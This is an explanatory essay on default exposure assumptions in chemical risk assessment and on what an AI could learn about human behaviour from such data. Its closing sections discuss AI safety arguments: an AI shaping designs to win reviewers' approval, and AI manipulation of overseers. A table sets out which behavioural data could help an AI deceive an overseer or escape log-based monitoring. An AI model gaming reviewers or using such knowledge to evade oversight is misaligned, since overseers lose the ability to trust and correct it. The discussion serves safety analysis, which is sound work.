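EPA tries to avoid stacking cautious assumptions by mixing high and average values. Its *Restoring Protective Human Health Criteria in Washington* (2022), a rule on pollutants in that state's waters, says the agency avoids "combining unlikely co-occurrences". The Superfund values for drinking water work similarly. If only daily water intake and years in the home varied, independently and with equal spreads, about 3.5% of people would exceed the product of the two 90th percentiles. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund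 risk assessments* gives EPA's goal as no more than 5% to 10% of exposed people above the target risk, and argues that the agency's exposure factors miss it. For water alone, the gap between 3.5% and that range looks small, but each further cautious value would widen it.

RIVM sets most ConsExpo factors at about the 75th percentile, or the 25th where a low value is the cautious one, as with room size. Its 2006 fact sheet puts the product of three such values at roughly the 98.5th percentile. But that figure is the share of people who don't exceed all three values at once, and many of them still exceed the product because one of their habits is extreme. For three independent lognormal factors with equal spreads, the product is only at about the 88th percentile, so about one person in eight gets a higher dose.

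### People who eat more fish than the default

A default can be cautious for most people and far too low for some. American limits on pollutants in rivers and lakes depend on how much fish regulators assume people eat. For a pollutant that reaches people only through fish:

limit in water = allowed daily intake ÷ (fish eaten per day × bioaccumulation factor)

The bioaccumulation factor compares the concentration in the fish with the concentration in the water. Suppose that an adult may take in 1 microgram a day and the factor is 1,000 liters per kilogram. The rates in the table are real, and most of them are from an EPA list from about 2020. The limits are invented:

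| Fish rate (g/day) | Who uses it | Number of 200 g portions | Limit in water (ng/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | Florida, until January 2027 | 1 a month | 154 |
| 22 | EPA's national default | 3 a month | 45 |
| 66.5 | Idaho | 2 a week | 15 |
| 142 | EPA's "subsistence" default, several tribes | 5 a week | 7.0 |
| 175 | Oregon and Washington | 6 a week | 5.7 |
| 389 | Umatilla reservation | 2 a day | 2.6 |
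| 865 | Spokane Tribe | 4 a day | 1.2 |

The figure of 6.5 grams of fish a day comes from a national survey of 1973–1974. The figure of 22 grams is the 90th percentile for American adults in NHANES from 2003 to 2010, counting only fish and shellfish from inland and nearshore waters. Someone who eats 389 grams a day from a river that just meets the pollutant limit based on 6.5 grams takes in about 60 times the allowed amount of the pollutant.

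The government of the Confederated Tribes of the Umatilla Indian Reservation has approved three fish consumption rates for different places: 175 grams a day, 389 on its reservation, and a treaty-based rate of 620. Oregon adopted stricter water quality standards in 2011 after years of work by tribes and others, according to *Taking Back Our River* by Columbia Riverkeeper, which campaigned for the standards.

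In Washington, EPA and the state agreed on 175 grams but fought for years over the rest of the formula. EPA proposed that rate in 2015, after consulting the tribes and reviewing surveys of their members, because treaties give tribes fishing rights in most of the state's waters. Washington adopted it in 2016. But the state used an older measure that leaves out what fish absorb from their food, and it assumed that people were not exposed to the pollutants from any other source. EPA rejected many of the state's limits and issued its own. It reversed itself in 2019 after an industry petition. The state and several tribes sued, and EPA restored the stricter limits in 2022. During the dispute, the state had a realistic fish consumption rate but limits that EPA scientists had found too weak.

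Florida kept assuming that people eat 6.5 grams of fish a day much longer. Its environmental agency concluded in 2016 that fish consumption had changed, and later planned a statewide survey but abandoned it after pandemic disruptions. EPA published new limits for 68 pollutants on December 4, 2026, based on 22 grams a day and effective a month later, according to ECOticias' *Florida's toxic pollutant limits assumed 6.5 grams of fish a day* (2026). EPA expects them to cost $16.9 million a year. EPA (2023) had proposed using 142 grams where the Seminole and Miccosukee tribes have rights to fish for subsistence outside their reservations, but dropped the five proposed limits for those waters. People who eat 142 grams of fish a day from water that just meets a limit based on 22 grams take in about 6.5 times the allowed amount of the pollutant.

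Federal policy on tribal rights may also change. EPA's *Water Quality Standards Regulatory Revisions To Protect Tribal Reserved Rights* (2024) required states to consider tribes' rights to fish, hunt and gather when setting water standards. The Trump administration argues that the rule exceeded EPA's authority, and in August 2026 the agency was close to proposing to rescind it (Willson, 2026, *EPA moves to rescind Biden-era tribal water quality rule*).

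Some commenters on the Washington rule argued that a lower fish consumption rate or a looser risk target would still protect everyone, including tribes. EPA's method lets a state accept a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 for the general public if the risk for heavy fish eaters stays below 1 in 10,000. If the state assumes a rate of 22 grams a day, people who eat up to 220 grams a day stay within that limit, but people who eat 389 grams face a risk of 1.8 in 10,000. A target of 1 in a million would lower their risk to 1.8 in 100,000, so a strict target can make up for a low fish rate. But regulators need to know how much the heaviest eaters eat to tell whether it does.

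Pollution can also lower the fish consumption rate that a survey finds. If people eat less fish because the river is dirty, a pollution limit based on what they now eat may let it stay dirty. EPA therefore recommends using, where data allow, a rate that scarce fish and worries about safety haven't reduced. Critics of the Washington rule replied that EPA had no scientific evidence of such a reduction and no guidance on how to allow for one. The two sides disagree about how much fish people would eat if it were plentiful and clean, which a survey of current habits can't settle.

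### Comparing defaults with measurements

In 2017, Martie van Tongeren and colleagues compared nearly 4,000 workplace measurements from Europe and the United States with estimates from ECETOC TRA and similar programs. The estimates were generally cautious, more so for powders than for volatile liquids. They were mostly less cautious when the predicted exposure was low, which is when a company is most likely to decide it needs no further data.

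Superfund's default of 200 milligrams of soil a day for young children looks reasonable as an upper bound near a former smelter in Idaho but too low in rural Bangladesh. In 2016, Ian von Lindern and colleagues worked backward from years of blood lead tests near the smelter and estimated that children under two swallowed about 90 milligrams of soil and dust a day on average, and older children 50 to 70. In rural Bangladesh, the estimate for a typical one-year-old was 234 milligrams a day.

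Defaults for skin contact often depend on a transfer coefficient, roughly the area of contaminated floor that a child's skin wipes clean in an hour. Researchers who calculated it from measurements got values from about 10 to 6,000 square centimeters an hour, and EPA's default for children indoors was close to the top of that range. The researchers also called for a standard way to measure residue on surfaces, so some of the 600-fold range probably comes from differences in method rather than in the children's behavior.

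### Tiered assessment

Regulators often begin with defaults and collect data only if they have to. This is called a tiered assessment:

1. The assessor estimates the dose with cautious defaults. If it is below the safe level, the assessment ends.
2. If it isn't, the assessor replaces the crudest assumptions with more realistic values.
3. If the product still fails, the company or the regulator collects data on how people use it, or builds a probabilistic model.
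4. If it fails again, the company has to change the product or the instructions, or give up on that use.

Suppose the safe level for the solvent in the furniture polish is an average of 10 milligrams per cubic meter over a day. The simplest European method gives 50, so the polish fails. ConsExpo's default living room has a volume of 58 cubic meters, which lowers the starting concentration to 17, and an air change every two hours, which lowers the 24-hour average to 1.4. The polish now passes, although nobody has asked people how they polish furniture.

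Cautious default assumptions save a great deal of work, since regulators have thousands of chemicals to assess and surveys are slow. EPA's *Exposure Assessment Tools by Lifestages and Populations* mentions E-FAST, a program that does the first tier of assessment for consumer products. EPA also designed its 1997 pesticide procedures as a first tier, after a 1996 law required it to consider people's combined exposure, especially that of infants and children.

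Tiering mostly corrects defaults that are too high. When a product fails, somebody collects data and may find that the default was exaggerated. Nobody collects data on products that pass, so a default that is too low can stay in use for years.

### Worst cases that need no behavioral data

An engineer who wanted to avoid behavioral data entirely could use physical limits. Nobody can spend more than 24 hours a day at home, and Superfund already assumes by default that residents breathe the air there for "the whole day". Replacing its defaults of 350 days a year for 26 years with every day of a 70-year life would raise the estimated lifetime exposure only 2.8 times, which would be acceptable in some assessments.

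For food, the physical limit can be far above what people eat. At 120 kilocalories per 100 grams, a person who ate nothing but fish would need about 2 kilograms a day. A contaminant limit based on that amount would be 91 times as strict as one based on 22 grams, and would make harmless waters count as unsafe. It would be only 2.3 times as strict as one based on the Spokane Tribe's rate, so the physical limit isn't an absurd guess for everyone, but knowing where it is absurd requires studying what people eat.

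Any less extreme default is a summary of behavior that somebody chose earlier. The 26-year default for residence reflects how often Americans move, and the 22-gram daily default for fish consumption depends on NHANES interviews, which some people refuse and in which others forget meals. An engineer can use these numbers without studying people only because someone else already has. The exposure scenarios also depend on knowledge of behavior. EPA assesses residue on toddlers' hands because people noticed that toddlers put their hands in their mouths.

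Defaults remove most of the detail in behavioral data. They keep rates and a few patterns, such as differences by age, but almost no sequences or reasons. That may appeal to someone who wants an AI to know little about people. But defaults aren't available for everything. According to EPA's *Exposure Assessment Tools by Media*, the handbook's chapter on consumer products has no summary of recommended values, because the products and the ways people come into contact with them vary so much.

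### The price of caution

If an exposure estimate is 6.8 times too high, the limit on a chemical in a product may be 6.8 times stricter than safety requires, and some useful products will be taken off the market. Buyers may then switch to something riskier. Cautious estimates can also distort priorities. Suppose one chemical causes 10 cancers a year and has an upper estimate of 12 based on good data. Another probably causes 2, but the data are so poor that its upper estimate is 40. An agency that ranks hazards by their upper estimates would deal with the second chemical first.

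*Perils of Prudence*, an essay from the time of EPA's 1986 cancer guidelines, criticizes most agencies for preferring the assumptions that give the higher risk, even if they are much less likely to be accurate. Some members of a National Academies committee defended cautious defaults, on the condition that EPA keep checking that each one is scientifically plausible as well as protective. Without those checks, nobody can tell how much safety a default adds or what its drawbacks are.

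Cautious default assumptions don't help when a pesticide is used in a way nobody thought of. In the 1990s, unlicensed exterminators in Mississippi, Ohio and other states sprayed hundreds of homes with methyl parathion, an insecticide meant for outdoor use on crops such as cotton. EPA had to move families out and decontaminate the houses. Doubling every assumption about farm workers would not have produced an exposure estimate for children living in the sprayed homes.

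## How much an AI could learn from these data, and by which route

Default scenarios keep most behavioral detail out of an assessment, but they don't exist for everything. A developer who wants an AI to estimate exposures will therefore probably have to let it use some facts about people. The AI could call an exposure model such as APEX as a tool and see only its results. The developer could instead train the AI on tables such as diaries, purchase records and job histories, or on the scientific literature about them.

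| What the AI gets | Rates | Patterns | Sequences | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from an exposure model | Yes | If it asks about each group separately | Hardly any | No |
| Tables | Yes | Yes | Some, mostly short | Only where a questionnaire or narrative records them |
| Scientific literature | Yes, as summaries | Yes, as summaries | A few, as case descriptions | Yes, in words |

The literature differs from the tables mainly in suggesting why people behaved as they did. The radon records of the French miners show that some men were exposed to more radon than their job titles implied, and the paper about those records suggests that the men took their breaks in forbidden areas to get away from the draft. A paper about calorie reports describes a woman who disliked admitting that she had eaten carrot cake three nights in a row, an embarrassment that a table of reported calories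 doesn't record.

A model trained only on tables would also lack language. "Bingo" would be a symbol that appears at certain hours in certain people's days. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that a language model trained from scratch on text from a single domain never learned to produce basic language. So a developer who wants an AI that can read tables and discuss them with an engineer will probably start from a general language model, which has already been trained on a great deal of text about people.

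### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. (Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers, have used it in discussing human models.) Uncertainty here means entropy, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over every value that X can take. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 1,000 equally likely values has about 10. The mutual information between X and Y is the entropy of X minus the average entropy that remains once Y is known:

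I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

In the invented example of baby wipes, one household in ten has a small child, so the entropy of "has a small child" is 0.47 bits. Among the 10.5% of households that buy wipes, the chance of having a small child is 57% and the entropy is 0.99 bits. Among the rest, the chance is 4.5% and the entropy is 0.26 bits. The average entropy, weighted by the number of households, is 0.34 bits, so the mutual information is 0.47 − 0.34, or 0.13 bits. A month's record of wipe purchases therefore removes, on average, a little over a quarter of the uncertainty about whether a household has a small child.

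### A limit on what a tool can pass on

Suppose an exposure model answers each query with one of 1,000 possible numbers. An answer can't carry more information about the data inside the model than its own entropy, which is at most log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. After 10,000 queries, the AI has received at most about 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, even if it chose each question based on earlier answers. This limit assumes that the model returns nothing else, such as a manual or an informative error message. A table of 100 such numbers counts as 100 answers.

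The diary database, CHAD, is much larger. It has 179,250 diary-days, and because EPA splits events at the hour, each day has at least 24 lines, or 4.3 million lines in all. Nobody seems to have measured how much information a line holds. Many lines are predictable, since someone who is asleep at two in the morning is probably asleep at three. The table tries three guesses:

| Assumed information per line | Whole database | Most that 10,000 answers could convey |
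|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 4.3 million bits | 2.3% |
| 5 bits | 21.5 million bits | 0.5% |
| 10 bits | 43 million bits | 0.2% |

An AI that only queries the tool can't reconstruct the diaries, even on the lowest guess of how much information they contain, because it gets about half a bit for each diary-day.

### Why a small leak can matter

Nearly all of those millions of bits are details that nobody needs, such as the minute at which one woman got into the shower in 1993. General facts about people take far fewer bits. A whole-number percentage takes less than 7 bits, so 100,000 bits could hold about 15,000 of them. The yes-or-no answer to whether parents tend to keep their children indoors after a smog warning takes 1 bit at most. A bound on the number of bits doesn't distinguish between 1,000 bits about showers and 1,000 bits about how people respond to warnings.

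An AI can also choose queries that separate behavior from chemistry. Suppose the tool takes a pollutant's concentration in each kind of place and returns the average exposure of a chosen group. If the outdoor concentration is 100 and every other concentration is zero, an answer of 7.0 means that the group spends 7% of its time outdoors, or an hour and 40 minutes a day. Someone tracing a source of pollution might run the same calculation for ordinary reasons. Repeating it for 76 ages, both sexes, weekdays and weekends, and five bands of temperature takes 1,520 queries. The AI could do this for six kinds of place within its 10,000 queries and get a fairly detailed timetable of where Americans spend their time.

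The tool would leak information more slowly if it simulated one random person for each query and returned only whether that person's dose exceeded a limit. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) calculates that distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips at a 90% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 queries would answer about 80 questions of the form "do 70% or 80% of this group exceed the limit?" Adding noise to the answers has a similar effect, but the usual methods aim to protect individuals while preserving averages, which are what this AI would be learning.

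The contents of a tool set a firmer limit on what an AI can learn from it. The diary file that APEX reads has no columns for income or smoking, so an AI can't get a smoking rate from APEX no matter how many questions it asks. If a tool is built on default values, an AI can learn only those values from it. A developer can better judge what an AI might learn about people from a tool by listing the behavioral facts in it than by counting bits.

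### Facts that no document states

Treutlein and colleagues used the coin calculation to study a different worry, that a model might piece together a fact from hints in its training data even after a developer deletes every statement of that fact. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 extra training on distances between known cities and cities labeled only with random numbers. The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers from the numbered ones, which no document named. When asked afterwards which city a number stood for, the model gave the right name, such as Paris, 56% of the time. It could also often pick out a typical local food.

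The models did worse on harder problems. When the hidden fact was a mixture of two mathematical functions, they beat chance but did poorly overall. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks both attempted. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of that time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

GPT-3.5 could answer "Paris" only because its earlier training had covered where Paris is. Prior knowledge probably matters in the same way for behavioral data. A general language model given diaries of children with asthma might connect their short afternoons outdoors with worried parents, because its training text included descriptions of such parents. A model trained only on the diaries could learn that the afternoons were short, but it would lack the background to make that connection.

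Experiments since then have had mixed results. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. One always answers in German, one gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and one favors words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model unlabeled examples of a chatbot's replies and asked it to identify itself. GPT-4o could name the German speaker. It struggled with the other two, and examples of the vowel habit made it less likely to give the right name. It was better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot.

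Describing behavior may be the more relevant skill. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mentions earlier work in which models learned from examples to pick the riskier of two options and could then, in some circumstances, report that they were risk-takers. Like those examples, purchase records and diaries list choices without explaining them. But the models were describing their own habits, and they had learned the word "risky" elsewhere.

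Newer models reason at length before answering, which helps them combine facts. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts. For example, it might learn separately that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, and then have to work out that dogs are warm-blooded. After training to reason about what it remembered, the model answered such questions about as well as a model that could read all the documents while answering. The skill carried over to a second set of facts that the reasoning training had not covered. Reversing a fact remained hard. A model that has seen only a celebrity's name followed by a description often can't name the celebrity from the description.

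A model could combine two tables from diet research in the same way, one showing that some dieters report eating less than they need and the other showing that their weight is stable. It could then conclude that people misreport what they eat, even if its developer had removed every paper on misreporting.

Smaller models trained from scratch may not get that far. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and asked a question that required following one link between people before looking up a year. No model reliably beat guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (word pieces) of training data. A developer who used only carefully chosen text about chemicals would probably have far fewer tokens. The resulting model might reason too poorly to infer much about people, but that would also make it less useful as a toxicologist.

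Extra training on narrow data can also change a model in ways that are hard to explain as inference. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to name Southern teams as its favorites and another to name coastal teams, with about 100 examples each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers differed from the original model's, but in similar ways and with no clear lean. Terry suggests the models may have learned to express opinions or become less coherent.

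### Taking a topic out of the training data

A developer who doesn't want an AI to know about people could try to remove text about them from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on a different subject in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text on areas of biology that might help someone make a weapon, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and measured the effect with harmless questions on related subjects. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a long list of keywords. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

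The filtered models did about as badly as guessing on questions where they had to judge each answer separately, and considerably worse than an unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The effect of filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training, and the researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

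The filtered models could still answer questions when given a passage containing the answer. So an AI that calls an exposure model can use what the tool returns, even if its training left that information out.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a subject closer to exposure assessment, from language models while keeping biology. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical words and phrases inside them. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Deleting words and phrases slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other subjects.

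The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model. At the largest size, a model trained without medical words and phrases was only as good with medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computing by a factor of only about 30. One reason may be that models can learn from short passages in documents about other things. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents.

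Other work suggests that a filtered model may learn a missing subject quickly once trained on it. *DETER* (2026) also used medicine, and its largest filtered model had about a billion parameters. That model caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical text after reading roughly 100,000 tokens of medical articles, about the length of one book. Training the model to be actively bad at medicine raised this to about 2.1 million tokens. These results don't directly contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting text is a different test from answering exam questions.

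Removing facts from a finished model is harder still, because the model can often rebuild them from related facts it keeps, according to *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026). Mutual information can also mislead here. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that a model can have zero mutual information with the documents a developer removed and still have learned about their subject from the remaining documents.

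### Why people are harder to remove than medicine

Biology and medicine are fairly compact subjects. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in a training set drawn from English Wikipedia. Information about people is spread through nearly everything else, since history, law, recipes and product complaints all show what people want and what annoys them. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem with books and other cultural works. The text that helps a model continue a famous passage is scattered over many documents, some of which may be older than the work.

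O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language. The amount of urine adults pass per kilogram of body weight is a precise fact. The knowledge that people hide what embarrasses them is spread thinly over an enormous amount of text, so filtering would probably work much less well for it.

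Removing human behavior from a model would also do more damage to its other abilities. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to gather a hazardous subject into one part of a model and then cut that part out. When the method removed biology, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of a general exam but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in its score. The subjects closest to human behavior include epidemiology and exposure assessment, which this AI is supposed to be good at. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models also benefit from text that looks worthless, including documents with their words shuffled. Throwing out most text that involves people would therefore probably weaken a model in general.

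A narrower option is to hide who the text is about. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), researchers replaced the names of people, places and events with placeholders before training, so that the model couldn't attach facts to them. This might keep a model from learning about a particular senator. But the model would still learn how people in general behave, because the text would still describe what they do, such as lying about cake.

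### Ten million choices

Exposure data record what people did, but usually not the options they turned down. To predict individual choices, a model needs many examples that include the situation and the options as well as the choice. Binz and colleagues (2025) describe such a model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a general language model from Meta, and trained it further on the results of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The experiments cover subjects such as risk-taking, learning from rewards and moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

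Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen in training better than existing psychological models did. The score here is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what the person really chose:

| Model | Score | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychological models built for particular kinds of experiment | 0.56 | 57% |
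| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

The extra training removed about 0.2 bits of uncertainty per choice. Llama had almost matched the specialized models before that, so it had already learned from ordinary text much of what they capture, though that text may have included descriptions of some of the experiments. Centaur also did well on experiments with new stories, changed rules or entirely new topics, which is closer to predicting how people will react to something new than any exposure model gets.

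Critics dispute what Centaur's accurate predictions mean more than they dispute the accuracy itself. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behavior without cognition, since it proposes no mechanisms and could be fitted to data that have nothing to do with human minds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching people's outputs doesn't show that the underlying process is similar. These are serious objections to Centaur as a psychological theory, but they do less to ease worries about manipulation, because a system that predicts a person's choices could exploit them whether or not it works the way the person's mind does.

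### Language models in place of survey respondents

Researchers have studied what language models learn about opinions from text by asking them to answer surveys as if they were particular people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews this work. An early study by Argyle and colleagues found that a model given a demographic description could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. Later studies found that models misrepresented the variation between people, matched some groups better than others, and changed their answers when researchers reordered or relabeled the options.

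AI models estimate poll results much more accurately on familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, AI estimates came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Using newer models didn't help. Verasight, the survey company that published the paper, has an interest in the result. Pew Research Center, whose work also depends on surveying real people, reports that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats, and understate how much people disagree.

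*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a study in which simulated answers came close to real public opinion on many questions but were least accurate on socially sensitive ones, where the models tended to give respectable answers. Real respondents also do this, as the cotinine tests show, so a simulated survey of smoking could be even less accurate than a real one.

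Part of this apparent knowledge of people may be knowledge of language. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), language models filling in missing survey answers did not always beat a simple method based on how similar the questions are in meaning. Someone who agrees that taxes are too high will probably agree that the government wastes money, and a program can guess this from the wording of the questions alone.

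In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated people built from demographic facts alone reproduced the main differences between groups. Only those built from a real person's survey answers also reproduced cases where the effect of one characteristic depended on two others. For exposure data, this suggests that tables of age, sex and income would give a general language model decent averages, and that detailed individual records such as those of UK Biobank would give it considerably more.

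### Records of whole lives

Nobody seems to have published a test of what a model learns about people's social lives from exposure or health data alone. The nearest examples use records that cover more than health. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) describes life2vec, a model trained from scratch on sequences of life events in Danish registers, including events related to health and income. It predicted deaths and some aspects of personality better than other methods trained on the same data. The personality result shows that a model given no description of human nature can find traces of character in administrative records, but it doesn't show that the model could describe what a person believes or why.

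In *LifeSentence* (2026), researchers trained an existing language model further on life events written out as sentences. The life histories it generated reproduced the gender pay gap, the higher earnings of educated people and the income women lose after having children. The researchers conclude that the way events occur together is enough to recover these patterns. That may be right, but the model's original training data probably already included text about all three.

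A cleaner test would train one model from scratch on CHAD, NHANES and similar files, then have it predict something none of them records, such as how parents respond to a new kind of smog warning. Giving the same questions to a general language model, with and without the files, would show how much of any success came from the data.

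## Whether population statistics count as a model of human minds

Exposure data would teach an AI something about people, and some AI safety researchers want it to learn as little about people as possible. Their definition of a human model is broad enough to include a table of how many hours people spend outdoors. Whether a developer should withhold that table depends on the reasons for leaving human models out, and those reasons apply much more to some of these data than to others.

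### Audits, bugs and manipulation

The main argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* concerns audits. The paper describes a hypothetical AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its builders test it on invented cities, and the designs look good and come with persuasive arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these designs more if the AI knew little about people. An AI with a good model of human judgment may have aimed partly for designs that people approve of, and it is easier to make a bad design look good than to produce a good one. They compare it to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, whose scores go up but become a worse guide to what the student knows.

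Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good 90% of the time. If the AI learns what reviewers look for and gets 80% of its bad designs approved, that figure drops to 53%. Meanwhile the share of designs that reviewers approve rises from 50% to 85%, so the AI seems to have improved. (All these numbers are invented.)

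Withholding human models doesn't completely remove the problem. When reviewers reject a flawed design, the developers change the AI and try again, and after many rounds they may end up with an AI whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only between versions of the AI.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a developer may by mistake build something slightly different from what was planned. Such mistakes seem more dangerous in a system that knows what people want. If a sign error made an AI pursue the opposite of its goal, the result would be worse if the goal had been to satisfy people than if it had been to solve puzzles. A system that understands people well can also work out what its overseers will overlook, which is why Kumar and Garrabrant call human modeling "very close to human manipulation in design space". They also worry that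 a detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer or might develop aims of its own, but these worries hardly apply to a table of averages.

They concede that even abstract tasks "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations", and exposure questions reveal more. An AI estimating a baby's dose of lawn pesticide can infer that people spray their lawns and let babies crawl on them.

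### An AI that knows only science

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, discussed a stricter version of the idea in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a "STEM AI" only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which partly show what a model is computing, to check that it isn't thinking about anything else. Hubinger expects such a model would be much worse at tricking people. He also thinks modeling an agent, such as a person, makes a model more likely to become agent-like itself. Restricting the subject matter isn't quite enough, because the model could build other models that think about the outside world.

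Hubinger suggests that a STEM AI could still be very valuable, for example by curing major illnesses. Curing them would at some point require facts about human behavior. An AI could find a molecule that kills a parasite without knowing anything about people, but a drug that patients must take four times a day may fail if they forget half the doses.

Hubinger's main reservation is that a STEM AI couldn't help align later AI systems with what people want, because its safety depends on never thinking about people. It could therefore make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

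### Can overseers tell the difference?

Garrabrant later thought the essay had left out the best reason for avoiding human models. In a conversation with Rohin Shah in February 2021, published that August, he said he worried most about whether overseers could tell what an AI was doing. He thought that after 20 years of work, researchers might be able to distinguish an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he saw no hope that they could distinguish an AI that thinks about people for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

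Shah agreed that an AI is harder to oversee when its work is close to manipulation, but he was more optimistic about oversight. He preferred to place human modeling on a scale from 0 to 10, and argued that an AI's position depends mainly on its task, since marketing takes a lot of human modeling and physics takes very little.

During the conversation, Shah accepted that the way people train an AI matters too. If they judge how it reasons as well as what it concludes, it will learn something about them from their feedback. He guessed that this might increase the human information in a physics AI by a factor of ten but add only about 1% in a marketing AI, and said he had made up the factor of ten.

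Shah also thought an AI's ignorance of people would protect them less as AI became more capable. A system somewhat smarter than people probably couldn't trick them if it knew nothing about them, but a far smarter one that wanted more resources could study the world, quickly learn about people and then deceive them. Both men thought the approach was unlikely to work. Garrabrant still wanted people to explore it, because its risks differ in kind from those of AI that learns from human overseers, and he wasn't satisfied with any of the alternatives.

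Tasks in exposure assessment fall across much of Shah's scale. Estimating a dose from tap water requires a few numbers on how much water people drink. Estimating what dieters actually eat requires some account of why they misreport it, and writing a warning that anglers will follow requires a theory of what they believe.

Garrabrant's concern becomes serious at about the same point. If overseers find that an AI has a number for the hours people spend in the kitchen, they can check whether it uses that number only to calculate a dose. But a representation of what embarrasses people would look much the same whether the AI was correcting a diet survey or planning to deceive someone.

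### What Shah thought it would cost

Shah had already objected to the essay in writing, arguing that an AI without human models would run into artificial limits on its performance. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. The most useful systems will gather the most bits and interpret them correctly, and they will understand people very well.

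An AI choosing the best of 1,024 hypothetical medicine bottle designs needs ten bits of information. If facts about chemistry and the strength of plastics supply six, 16 designs remain, which differ in whether toddlers can open them and whether grandparents can. The AI can't choose among those without facts about toddlers and grandparents.

Shah thought developers could accept such a loss only if strong global coordination held back the most useful AI systems, or if one developer got far ahead of the others and chose restraint. Otherwise, somebody would build the more useful system. He preferred to accept that AI systems will have human models and work out how to deal with them.

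His argument is about knowing what people want from the AI, not what they do. Someone designing a medicine bottle needs to know a lot about what people do but very little about what they want, since nearly everyone wants toddlers to stay out of the medicine. That makes exposure assessment one of the better cases for a compromise, because a task can depend heavily on behavior without depending much on a model of anyone's wishes.

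### Which of these data could help an AI deceive someone

| Data | Use in deceiving an overseer | Use in causing harm without deceiving anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Hours outdoors | Roughly when people are away or asleep | Where a pollutant would reach the most people |
| Mouthing rates | None that is obvious | Which surfaces would expose toddlers most |
| Corrections for misreported diets | How people bend their answers toward what a questioner seems to want | Little |
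| Codes for intent in injury records | When people write down a deliberate act as an accident | How people get past safeguards |
| Job-strain scores | Which occupations feel rushed or bored | Little |

Hours outdoors and mouthing rates would hardly help an AI deceive an overseer. An AI with a clock could already guess when people are asleep, and mouthing rates have no bearing on what a toxicologist notices in a report. These data matter more for the argument about bugs. If a sign error made an AI maximize exposure instead of minimizing it, an AI that knew only chemistry could make a product more toxic, but one that also had mouthing rates would know where people touch it.

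The corrections for diet reports are different because they describe how people answer questions. The Colorado trial measured how much one letter changed what women said they ate, which is the kind of number a manipulator would want.

Hospital intent codes that list gunshot assaults as accidents could teach an AI that people who keep records tend to assume a mishap when nobody has written down a motive. That would be useful to a system whose overseers search its logs for signs of deliberate misbehavior.

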